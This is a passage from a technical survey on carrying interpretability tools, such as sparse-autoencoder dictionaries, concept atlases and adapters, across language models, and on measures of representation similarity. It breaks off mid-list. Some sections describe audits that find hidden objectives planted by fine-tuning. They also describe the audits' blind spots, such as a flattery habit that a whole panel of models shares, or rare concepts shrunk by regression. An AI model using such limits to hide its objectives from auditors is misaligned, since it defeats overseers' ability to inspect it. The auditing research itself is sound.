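The second term is small only if the old classifier still gives correct answers on the new embeddings, which keeps them comparable with the stored ones. A language model's developer could similarly add a term that keeps the store's vectors valid on labelled examples. The added term would restrict what the new model can learn. Training with it would also resemble fine-tuning against a fixed probe, so the readings could stay correct on the training examples while the model learned to represent the concept differently.

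Adapters need text that both encoders have processed, but vec2vec, a 2025 method by Jha, Zhang and colleagues, does not. It starts with two collections of embeddings from different encoders, with no record of which items correspond, and trains networks to translate between them through a common space. The training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from the target encoder's real embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that keep nearby items close together. The method worked well enough on text embeddings to raise a security concern, because someone who steals only the vectors could translate them into a familiar encoder's space and infer what the documents were about.

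A store's managers can normally run both versions of a model on the same text, so they have little reason to do without paired examples unless the developer has withdrawn one version and only its saved activations remain. Even then, vec2vec's results are for embeddings of whole texts, which are trained so that distance reflects similarity of meaning, and inner activations may not have that property. Matching by overall shape could also cause the red and blue swap that worried Bricman, because it could confuse two concepts that have nearly the same relations to everything else.

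## Attaching new models to one fixed dictionary

Developers who use translation maps have to fit a new one for every pair of model versions. They could instead keep one dictionary fixed, interpret its features once, and connect each new model to it by training only the parts specific to that model. The existing systems closest to an external concept store are based on this approach, called attachment.

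*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provided a starting point, a single SAE with a dictionary shared by several vision models. The SAE encodes activations from any of the models and decodes them to approximate the activations of any other. During training, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all of them decode it. The features it found range from colours and textures to parts of objects. But Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that the method has no procedure for adding a model later while keeping the dictionary frozen. A store built this way would need retraining, and probably new descriptions, whenever a model was added.

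### Mapping a new model onto labelled features

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, attach models to a dictionary that already has labels. Their "concept atlas" is a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and a machine-written description for each. They run Gemma and the new model on the same 500,000 short passages. For each passage, they keep only the highest value that each atlas feature and each of the new model's neurons reaches. This gives two tables, $A_c$ for the atlas and $A_s$ for the new model, with one row per passage. After scaling every row to length 1, they solve

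$$\min_T \lVert A_s - A_c T^{\top} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^{\top} = I .$$

The constraint lets $T$ rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Statisticians call fitting a map under this constraint orthogonal Procrustes. Each row of $T$ describes one of the new model's neurons as a mixture of atlas features. To find "chess" in the new model, a user picks the atlas feature for chess and reads how strongly each neuron is associated with it. These scores form a vector in the new model's space, and the method uses that vector for both reading and steering.

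To test the map, Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons from one layer of a Llama chat model, generated passages to fit each neuron's description, and checked which neuron the atlas pointed to. The right neuron almost always came first (the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect). These were favourable cases, because the researchers had kept only neurons that had reliable descriptions and were activated by their generated passages.

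Reading was weaker. For each of 100 randomly chosen atlas features, the researchers used the translated vector to rank passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 for the models in the main comparison, but average precision was only 0.36 to 0.49. Average precision is the share of correct passages in the ranking down to each correct one, averaged over all the correct ones. Guessing would give 0.046, so the map transferred a good deal of information about the features. Even so, an auditor using this ranking would find many passages that don't activate the feature.

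Steering did better. Adding a vector at one layer, at the best strength, closed 24% to 55% of the gap between how often the model usually writes about a concept and 100%. Steering five Llama layers at once closed 85% of it. When the researchers steered the model towards London, its usual scarecrow joke became one about a Londoner who brings a ladder to a party.

Results depend heavily on the fitting method. Linear regression without the constraint got a reciprocal rank of 0.03 in the neuron test, although it had reached 0.85 with only a fiftieth of the passages. Keeping only the highest value in each passage also discards that value's position. The refusal entry reads the model at one particular token, so this kind of map cannot carry it over exactly.

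### Fitting only a decoder

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, build their dictionary from a panel of models instead of a single one. An encoder $E$ takes in the activations of all four panel models on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths, from which each model's decoder $D_i$ rebuilds that model's activation:

$$z = E(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4), \qquad \hat h_i = D_i z .$$

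The dictionary has 65,536 features. To attach a new model, Wu and Che freeze everything and fit one more linear decoder, $D_\star$, which predicts the new model's activation $h_\star$ from the panel's feature strengths. People therefore interpret the features only once, and attaching a model takes little more than a regression.

The drawback is that the new model's own activation never enters $z$. Suppose a developer's update destroys a model's ability to recognise phishing. Given a request for a phishing email, the four panel models would still activate the dictionary's phishing feature, so its strength would be as high as ever. The only sign of the change would be in $D_\star$, where the vector for that feature should be shorter. Wu and Che accordingly use the length of each decoder vector, relative to the model's median, as a measure of how much the model supports the feature. (Computing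 $z$ also means running all four panel models on every text.)

This measure could mislead for rare concepts, because ridge regression, the fitting method, shrinks vectors when there is little data. If a feature overlaps with no others, its vector is multiplied by $S/(S + \lambda)$, where $S$ is the sum of the feature's squared strengths over the fitting text and $\lambda$ is the penalty. One set of experiments used about 52,600 tokens and $\lambda = 1000$. With a strength of 2 whenever it is active, such a feature's vector would keep 98% of its length if the feature were active on 10,000 of those tokens, but only 7% if it were active on 20. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the new model doesn't use a concept because the concept was rare in the fitting text.

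The vectors can still work as write directions. Adding the vectors for ten refusal features raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Wu and Che fitted both decoders only on neutral text.

They used five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen. Mistral and Qwen can therefore each be compared as a panel member in one atlas and a newcomer in the other.

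| Model | Role in the atlas | Variance unexplained (FVU) | Rise in loss after the splice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Panel member | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Held out, then attached | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Panel member | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Held out, then attached | 0.59 | 0.27 |

For Qwen, the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions also rose, from about 0.18 to 1.25. A loss increase of 1.04 means that the model gives the correct next token about a third of its former probability, on geometric average. The atlas is not a reliable full account of Qwen, though its individual features might still be useful.

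Wu and Che interpret the gap as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. The experiment rules out the simplest alternative, that a dictionary of this type can't represent Qwen. But being in the panel gives a model two advantages. The encoder receives its activations, and training shapes the features to reconstruct them. A held-out model could therefore do badly even if it had exactly the same concepts as the panel, as long as their strengths varied differently from text to text.

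### The leftover part

The leftover, $r = h_\star - D_\star z$, is the part of $h_\star$ that $D_\star$ fails to reconstruct. Wu and Che train a second, smaller SAE on it, so an attached model has two lists of features, one from the panel and one of its own. The second list is valuable for a concept store because it can hold concepts that the frozen dictionary lacks.

To test whether the second list would reveal hidden objectives, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue three of them: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained leftover dictionaries on the models' answers and ranked the features by how much more active they were on answers that pursued the objective than on control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired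 runs. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Pushing the activations away from the top six leftover features during generation eliminated the planted behaviour, though it could also make the answers generic.

The idea is sound because the atlas accounts for ordinary vocabulary and the usual style of chat replies, so these no longer take up places in the second dictionary. But the researchers also trained that dictionary on concentrated data. In the Lunaria test, 59% of its training tokens came from answers to the prompts that trigger the objective. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder each trained on 400 million tokens, so the choice of text may account for some of the difference. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts trigger a hidden objective would not have such transcripts.

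A feature in the leftover may be a concept that the panel already has. Wu and Che call these features "panel-uncovered" and "panel-unreconstructed" interchangeably, but only the second term is sure to be accurate. Even for panel members, the atlas leaves 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained, so much of any leftover is probably ordinary reconstruction error. The leftover also includes differences in how strongly the models represent a concept. Suppose the panel has a concept at strength 2 on each of two texts, while the new model has it at 1 on one text and 3 on the other. The decoder can do no better than predict 2 both times, which leaves −1 and +1 in the leftover even though all five models share the concept.

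Qwen's leftover contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. The audit used prompts where Qwen always refused a politically sensitive question or always framed its answer around law and order. Suppressing the group lowered the refusal rate to 64% and the law-and-order share to 42%, and barely affected responses to 100 prompts on topics such as recipes and code. This is reasonable evidence that the features influence these answers. They may not be peculiar to Qwen, however, because the other four models all come from Western developers. Wu and Che acknowledge that a panel including models with more similar training might have absorbed the same features into the shared dictionary.

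### One adapter pair per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models through a shared space that is dense, meaning that its 3,072 coordinates have no separate meanings. They call the system a Universal Activation Bus. Probes, SAEs and other tools plug into the shared space. Each model has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \Phi_{\text{in}}\big(A_{\text{enc}}\, N(h)\big), \qquad \hat h = N^{-1}\big(A_{\text{dec}}\, \Phi_{\text{out}}(z)\big) .$$

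Here $N$ evens out the scale of a model's activations and removes correlations between their coordinates. The matrices $A_{\text{enc}}$ and $A_{\text{dec}}$ are the model's adapter pair, and $\Phi_{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{out}}$ are small networks that all the models share. Kim and colleagues trained the system on four source models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The loss falls as each model better recovers its own activation and the other models' activations from $z$, and as the models place the same text closer together in the shared space.

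After that, the shared networks and existing adapters stay frozen. A new model trains only its adapter pair, on

$$\lVert N(\hat h) - N(h) \rVert^2 + \lVert z(x) - \bar z(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar z(x)$ is the average position that the source models give to text $x$. Unlike the decoder-only method, this one places the new model using the model's own activation.

The main test was to attach OLMo-2-7B. The researchers took a text's position in OLMo or a source model and searched for the same text among another model's 3,600 positions. The nearest position belonged to the same text at least 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 61–69% on a second collection, which contained many similar texts from nine narrow groups such as mathematics and sentiment. Linear probes for nine properties, trained on the source models' positions, had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo without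 any adjustment. The refusal probe scored 0.970 on OLMo, slightly better than on any source model. The bias probe scored 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on the source models.

However, retrieval accuracy is a poor measure of how much of an activation survives, because picking one text out of 3,600 takes only about 12 bits of information. A round trip through the shared space preserved about 98% of the variance in the source models' normalized activations, but only 73% in OLMo's. When Kim and colleagues attached OLMo using just 3,000 text positions, its explained variance was −0.55, worse than always returning the average activation, yet retrieval still found the right text 88% to 89% of the time. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space can hold, which probably explains part of the lost variance.

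The researchers also trained one SAE on the shared space. It activated 32 features for each text, and any two models had about 24 of these in common, whether or not one of them was OLMo. Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised its loss by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for an SAE trained on OLMo alone. Kim and colleagues express this as 94% of the usefulness retained, but their scale, like loss recovered, uses a baseline that makes scores look high.

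A tool can also fail for one concept while working well on average. The researchers sent activations through the shared space to a natural language autoencoder made for Qwen2.5-7B, then had a classifier guess from the autoencoder's text which of the nine groups the input came from. For OLMo, the classifier was right 85% of the time overall but only 6% on sentiment. The linear sentiment probe worked well on OLMo (0.968), so the model's position in the shared space still contained the sentiment information.

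All these results come from models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate model and Llama-3.2-3B and used it to find matching texts among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The rejected models include Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama didn't change which models passed.

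The clean split may reflect something about the scale of the activations, or about the layer halfway through each model where the screen read them, that a simple linear map can't handle. The models don't necessarily have different concepts, since Wu and Che attached a version of Mistral-7B with moderate success, and Ognev and colleagues included the smaller Gemma 3 1B in their shared dictionary.

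The screen should be less of a problem for someone who maintains a store for one family of models. Kim and colleagues later attached ten more models of 1 to 15 billion parameters, all from the same families as the source models. Retrieval stayed at 99.9% or higher for all ten. The variance kept ranged from 59% to 98% and was lowest for the largest model.

### An encoder and a decoder for each model

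Ognev and colleagues return to a sparse dictionary, with 32,768 features, and give each model its own encoder and decoder for it. Encoder $m$ turns an activation into a list of strengths $a_m$, and in half of the training steps the models vote on which 128 features to use:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right) .$$

Each model then reconstructs its activation from those features, using its own strengths for them. In the other half of the steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all of them, so that each model learns to work alone. Another loss term trains each decoder to reconstruct its model's activation from another model's strengths.

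Dividing by $\lVert a_m \rVert$ keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. Suppose one model's strengths are $(3, 4, 0)$, another's are $(0, 300, 400)$, and only one feature can be selected. Adding the raw strengths gives $(3, 304, 400)$, so the third feature is selected even though the first model doesn't use it. After scaling, the strengths are $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum is $(0.6, 1.4, 0.8)$, so the second feature, which both models use, is selected instead. In an early version of the system without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence.

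In this design the models share no vectors. The fixed part of the dictionary is the numbering, the descriptions, and the original models' encoders and decoders. For example, one rare feature responds to the word "free" in all four original models, but each model has its own pair of vectors for it. An entry in a store would have one description and a separate pair of vectors for each attached model.

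The four original models are base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. With features selected separately for each model, explained variance averaged 0.803, or 96.6% of the 0.831 that SAEs dedicated to one model achieved. Ognev and colleagues' own version of the universal SAE, trained on the same text, reached 0.760. The strengths of a typical feature correlated at 0.785 between models. The best matches between dedicated SAEs for different models typically correlated at about 0.43, while two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds reached 0.77. So models that share this dictionary agree about as well as two separate dictionaries for a single model. However, the training objective directly rewards this agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the models would have arrived at these features by themselves.

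Each new model gets a new encoder and decoder, which learn to reconstruct its activations. Half of the time they use features selected by the original models, and otherwise features selected by the new model itself. Including the new model's own selections in training raised Qwen3.5-2B's explained variance from 0.349 to 0.779 when it selected features without the original models.

Ognev and colleagues compared this with their own implementations of the other two ways of attaching a model to a labelled dictionary. The figures give explained variance as a share of what a dedicated SAE achieves for the same model.

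| What the new model trains | Gemma 3 1B, held out | Qwen3.5-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Decoder only, as in Wu and Che | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map to and from an original model, as in Puri and colleagues | 69.2% | 67.0% |

The ranking is expected, since the winning method trains the most parameters and is the only one that trains an encoder on the new model. The table is also somewhat unfair to the other methods. Puri and colleagues designed their map for finding and steering concepts, not for reconstruction. The decoder-only version here uses strengths from the single original model that works best, whereas Wu and Che use an encoder that combines the whole panel. The comparison also reverses one earlier finding. For reconstruction, Ognev and colleagues got better results with ridge regression than with orthogonal Procrustes, so the best way to fit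 a map depends on its purpose.

Gemma's encoder seems to have mostly kept the meanings of the old feature numbers, although the freedom that helps reconstruction could also have let it change them. Feature strengths in the attached Gemma correlated with those in the original models at 0.785, the same as among models trained together. For a typical feature, 32 of the 50 places in the text where it was strongest were the same in Gemma and an original model.

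### How well the descriptions and effects carry over

Attaching a new model to a fixed dictionary saves interpretation work only if the existing descriptions are good. Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each of 100 sampled features and scored it in all four models with FADE, an automated test of descriptions. Only 10.6% of the description-model pairs reached their required clarity score of 0.9. The dedicated SAEs scored lower, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so the problem lies mostly with automatic descriptions or SAE features in general. But a store that interpreted its features this way would pass on mostly unclear descriptions to each new model.

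Descriptions that passed in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. In a separate test, the researchers described each of 90 features four times, once from each model's examples without looking at the others. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the features. The researchers had picked most of these features because they were widely used and their strengths were well correlated, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

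Features that have similar meanings in two models may not have similar effects. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score for how well it captures what the model is reading and an output score for how well it influences what the model writes. Between pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. A correlation of 0.48 means that a feature's output score in one model accounts for about 23% of the variation in its output score in another. The researchers conclude that the features are partly aligned in function but have not been shown to be causally equivalent.

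In the steering tests, a feature for the geology of rock layers moved the output of all four models towards that subject. Features that detect single words, such as the names of months, had no such effect in any model, however strongly the researchers applied them. A writable store would therefore need to record whether editing an entry works for each attached model.

### What a fixed dictionary leaves out

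The largest model in any of these experiments has about 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. Each system also uses only one layer of each model at a time. Ognev and colleagues use a layer about 85% of the way through each model. In an earlier version that used the middle layers, Gemma fell to 92% of a dedicated SAE's score when choosing features alone. A store that covers a whole model would need many dictionaries, and nobody has shown how entries at different layers should relate.

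The choice of text excludes some concepts. The shared dictionary was built from base models' activations on English educational web pages. Ognev and colleagues later attached the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 100.6% of its dedicated SAE's score, but they measured this on the same kind of web text, where a chat model has no requests to refuse. Their procedure for matching text between models also skips special tokens, so the dictionary has probably never been given an activation like the one the refusal entry describes.

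Comparing a new model with a panel also misses any trait it shares with the whole panel. If all four panel models had learned to flatter their users, the atlas would contain an ordinary feature for flattery, and a new model with the same habit would leave nothing unusual in the leftover. People could still find and judge the feature in the dictionary, but the comparison would not draw their attention to it. Wu and Che suggest using vetted safe models as the panel, which would help only to the extent that the vetting had caught the models' shared habits.

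As with SAEs trained from different seeds, a feature number has meaning only within its own dictionary. In the atlas without Mistral, feature 60332 responds to phishing, secret tracking and other deceptive requests. Nothing ties that number to the same concept in the atlas without Qwen, and Wu and Che never compare numbers between the two. Each entry must therefore name the exact dictionary it belongs to, and everyone who uses the store must keep that dictionary.

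Freezing the shared dictionary also means that new concepts can only go into leftover dictionaries, one for each attached model. Each has its own numbering and needs new descriptions. If two successive versions of a model both had a leftover feature for the same new concept, someone would have to match the two by hand or with a translation map. After several versions, the managers would have to either keep the old shared core with a growing set of separate additions or switch to a new dictionary, which would make every existing entry obsolete.

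## What evidence would show that two representations are equivalent

Two models can represent a concept in the same way in several senses. An entry might give the same readings in both models or have the same effect on their output, and either can be true without the other. Ognev and colleagues, for instance, found that features that respond to similar text only partly match in their effects. Anyone who calls two entries equivalent therefore has to say in what respect, and how large a difference they would tolerate.

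### A dispute about sameness of content

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the content of a concept is its position in a network's activation space, so two concepts are similar when their positions are close. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that this works only within a single space. To compare a concept across two networks, someone must first establish that the dimensions of both spaces stand for the same things, which brings back the question of what makes two meanings the same. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, some dimensions have no counterpart.

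Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks' representations can be compared without matching their dimensions. Their method gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. If three colours lie 1, 4 and 5 units apart in one network and 2, 8 and 10 units apart in the other, the correlation is 1, however many neurons each network has.

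Laakso and Cottrell tested their similarity measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.934. Networks trained on three different encodings of the light measurements correlated above 0.8, but the encodings were fairly similar. In another experiment, some networks received only a number for each sample's place in the list. Their correlation with networks that received the light measurements was about 0.3, although both kinds had learned the task. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

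Churchland called the method a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question, because the distances describe patterns of neural activity and a separate argument is needed to show that similar patterns have similar contents. They also doubted that a match on shared dimensions is enough. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are alive. Their concepts match on every dimension they share and still seem quite different. A third objection concerned function. A pattern in a few neurons that makes an animal flee may not have that effect once the same neurons are part of a larger brain.

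The first objection is logically correct, and it applies to concept stores, since two models with identical distances could both have learned "schmarmful" intent. The objection about function is easier to deal with, because people can run a network and see what a pattern does. A store's managers need to know which uses of an entry still work in the new model, and they don't have to settle what meaning is to find out. Different tests give evidence about different uses.

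### Comparing geometry

The least demanding tests compare only the arrangement of activations. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes $n$ texts and finds the $k$ texts closest to each one, separately in each model. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for text $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the models share an average of 3 of each text's 10 nearest neighbours, they score 0.3. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, or on any texts beyond the $k$-th neighbour.

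Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of the sizes of the relations as well. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per text and the average activation subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

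where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to making a table of dot products between all pairs of texts in each model and measuring how well the two tables line up. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the axes or rescaling all of them together has no effect on it, but stretching one axis does.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are texts. This gave them a practical reason not to use such a measure. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts, for example, it could not distinguish one full-rank representation from another.

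Orthogonal Procrustes distance first rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures what separates them. If both sets are centered and scaled to a total squared length of 1, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 to 2. A CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0 mean the same thing, that one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. The two measures differ in how they treat imperfect matches.

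If activations vary in eleven perpendicular directions, with a variance of 10 in the first and 1 in each of the others, deleting the ten low-variance directions removes half of the total variance. CKA squares the variances, so the first direction counts for 100 and the other ten together for 10, and the score between the original and reduced activations is still $10/\sqrt{110} = 0.95$. The squared Procrustes distance is $2 - 2\times 10/\sqrt{200} = 0.59$, which shows the loss much more clearly.

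In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found the same weakness in a real model. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and deleted its directions of variation one by one, starting with the smallest. Before any deletions, a linear probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They then recorded the point at which each measure first showed a change larger than the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

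| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The third measure, a weighted average of canonical correlations, is the most sensitive in these tests but reacts too much to harmless changes. Under this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model trained from another seed. Procrustes distance was the best compromise in these tests. In one group of tests, which used the measures to predict accuracy on unusual data, none of them did significantly better than chance.

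CKA can also be too low. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, describes work in which moving a single data point in one of two identical representations could bring CKA almost to zero without affecting how well the classes separate. An outlier that is far enough away supplies most of the variance, so it dominates the score. This matters for language models, whose activations at the start of a text are often very large.

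Unrelated representations can score high as well. For random, normally distributed activations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ texts, the expected linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 texts. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the score, but wider models still score higher even when their representations are no more similar.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct similarity scores for chance. They pair each text's activation in one model with a random text's activation in the other, compute the score, and repeat this 200 times. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of these shuffled scores exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. For example, a raw score of 0.90 with $\tau = 0.85$ becomes 0.33. Researchers often compare every layer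 of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more layer pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on each shuffled set.

These geometric measures ignore rotations and reflections of the axes, so even with a perfect score, the managers would still need a translation map to move a vector from one model to another.

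### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious claim about matching geometry, that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different media are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They argued that few representations serve many tasks at once, so models that perform more tasks have fewer ways to differ, and that larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. If they are right, a store's entries should become easier to move between models as the models improve.

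"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared models by nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's $k = 10$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. The paper also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the pictures.

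*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures. For one pair of models, the overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. In the small collection, a picture of a car has few other cars near it, so both models pick those. In the large one, the vision model picks cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make. When the neighbourhood was set to the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The two models' representations are therefore similar for broad categories but differ in finer similarities.

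Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a larger collection makes the test stricter, so part of the fall in the score reflects a change in what it measures. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, but add that agreement fell far less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models on the same large collections. Models of the same medium therefore share fine structure that vision and language models do not share with each other. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. The link between a language model's ability and its overlap with vision models has also weakened. Recent language models score higher on reasoning benchmarks than the ones Huh and colleagues tested, but their overlap with vision models has levelled off.

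Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge only on which inputs are close to each other, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two properties, because neighbour overlap is both local and indifferent to distance. The paper adds a measure that also ignores distance but covers the whole collection. It links all of each model's inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with ability. Agreement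 weakened at both the local and whole-collection scales when distances had to match too.

Shi and colleagues dispute both findings. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the shared links, so the "global" measure mostly repeats the local one. They also show that calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They attribute the conflict to the studies using different tests, since a pair of models can pass one test and fail a stricter one.

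That reading is sensible, but it leaves the original claim much weaker than its name suggests. The evidence so far supports coarse structure shared between language and vision, but not a single shared representation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects to the theory, noting that the argument for convergence assumes each kind of sensor records events one-to-one, with nothing lost. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) revives Fodor and Lepore's complaint that without a criterion for what a representation is about, alignment could come from spurious correlations.

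The problem is easier for a store that serves language models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the similarity of captions within one category, such as a breed of dog, and the rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. The store's managers can also fit a map between representations before comparing them. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), which studies models of astronomical images, examines whether representations become more alike as models grow, or stay different but become easier to translate. It measures neighbour agreement on the same unseen objects before and after fitting a linear map. A store that translates its entries needs agreement only after the map is fitted.

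### Running one model on another's activations

None of these scores depends on whether a model uses the structure they measure. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace some contradictory findings in comparisons of brains and artificial networks to people drawing conclusions about mechanism from similarity alone. Model stitching tests use more directly. It runs the early layers of model $f$, passes the activation through a small trained map $h$, and lets the later layers of model $g$ finish the job:

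$$F(x) = g_{\text{late}}\big(h(f_{\text{early}}(x))\big).$$

If the combined model performs well, $f$'s activations contain what $g$'s later layers need, in a form that $h$ can convert. Huh and colleagues credit the method to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who lost little performance when they connected a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places. They found that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

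A good stitch is weaker evidence of equivalence than it appears, because training $h$ on the final task rewards any map that produces the right answer. Suppose $g$ recognises handwritten digits, and $f$ assigns each of the ten digits an arbitrary point in a high-dimensional space, with no information about shape. Unless these ten points happen to be affinely dependent, a linear map with a shift can send them to any ten targets, so it can send the point for "7" to a typical activation for 7 in $g$, and likewise for the other digits. The stitched model would be perfectly accurate, even though $f$ and $g$ share only the ten labels.

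High accuracy after stitching two models together may not show that their representations are equivalent. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected small image classifiers and got high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of the other, even though those layers should do quite different work. They suspect that the stitch produces activations unlike those the receiving layers normally get, but which happen to give similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that activations far outside the receiving model's normal range still performed well. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses a related failure found by Smith, Mannering and Marcu, in which the stitched model uses clues that neither original model had relied on.

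Fitting $h$ to match the receiver's activations, and only then measuring performance, removes much of this freedom. Chen and colleagues' translation maps between language models were closer to this, so their low loss for GPT-2 is better evidence than a low loss from a stitch trained on the loss itself. Predicting the next of some 50,000 tokens in every context also takes far more information than naming one of ten digits. It would still be worth stitching in an untrained network with the same architecture, to see how much of the performance comes from $h$ and $g$ alone. Stitching in both directions would also help, since a model that has everything $g$ needs and a lot more would pass in only one direction.

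Similar geometry implies that stitching should work. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on the error after stitching that depends on how well the two models' tables of dot products agree. However, a working stitch does not imply that the representations are similar.

Like the splice test, stitching can also miss the loss of a single concept that barely affects the average.

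### Swapping one variable at a time

An interchange intervention tests a claim of the form "this network follows this simpler procedure, and this part of the activation holds this variable". Researchers call such a claim a causal abstraction.

A network that adds three numbers has hidden activation $(a, b, c)$ and outputs the sum of its coordinates. Suppose we want to test the hypothesis that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and that $S$ lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$.

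1. Choose a base input, say $(1, 2, 3)$, and a source input, say $(4, 5, 9)$.
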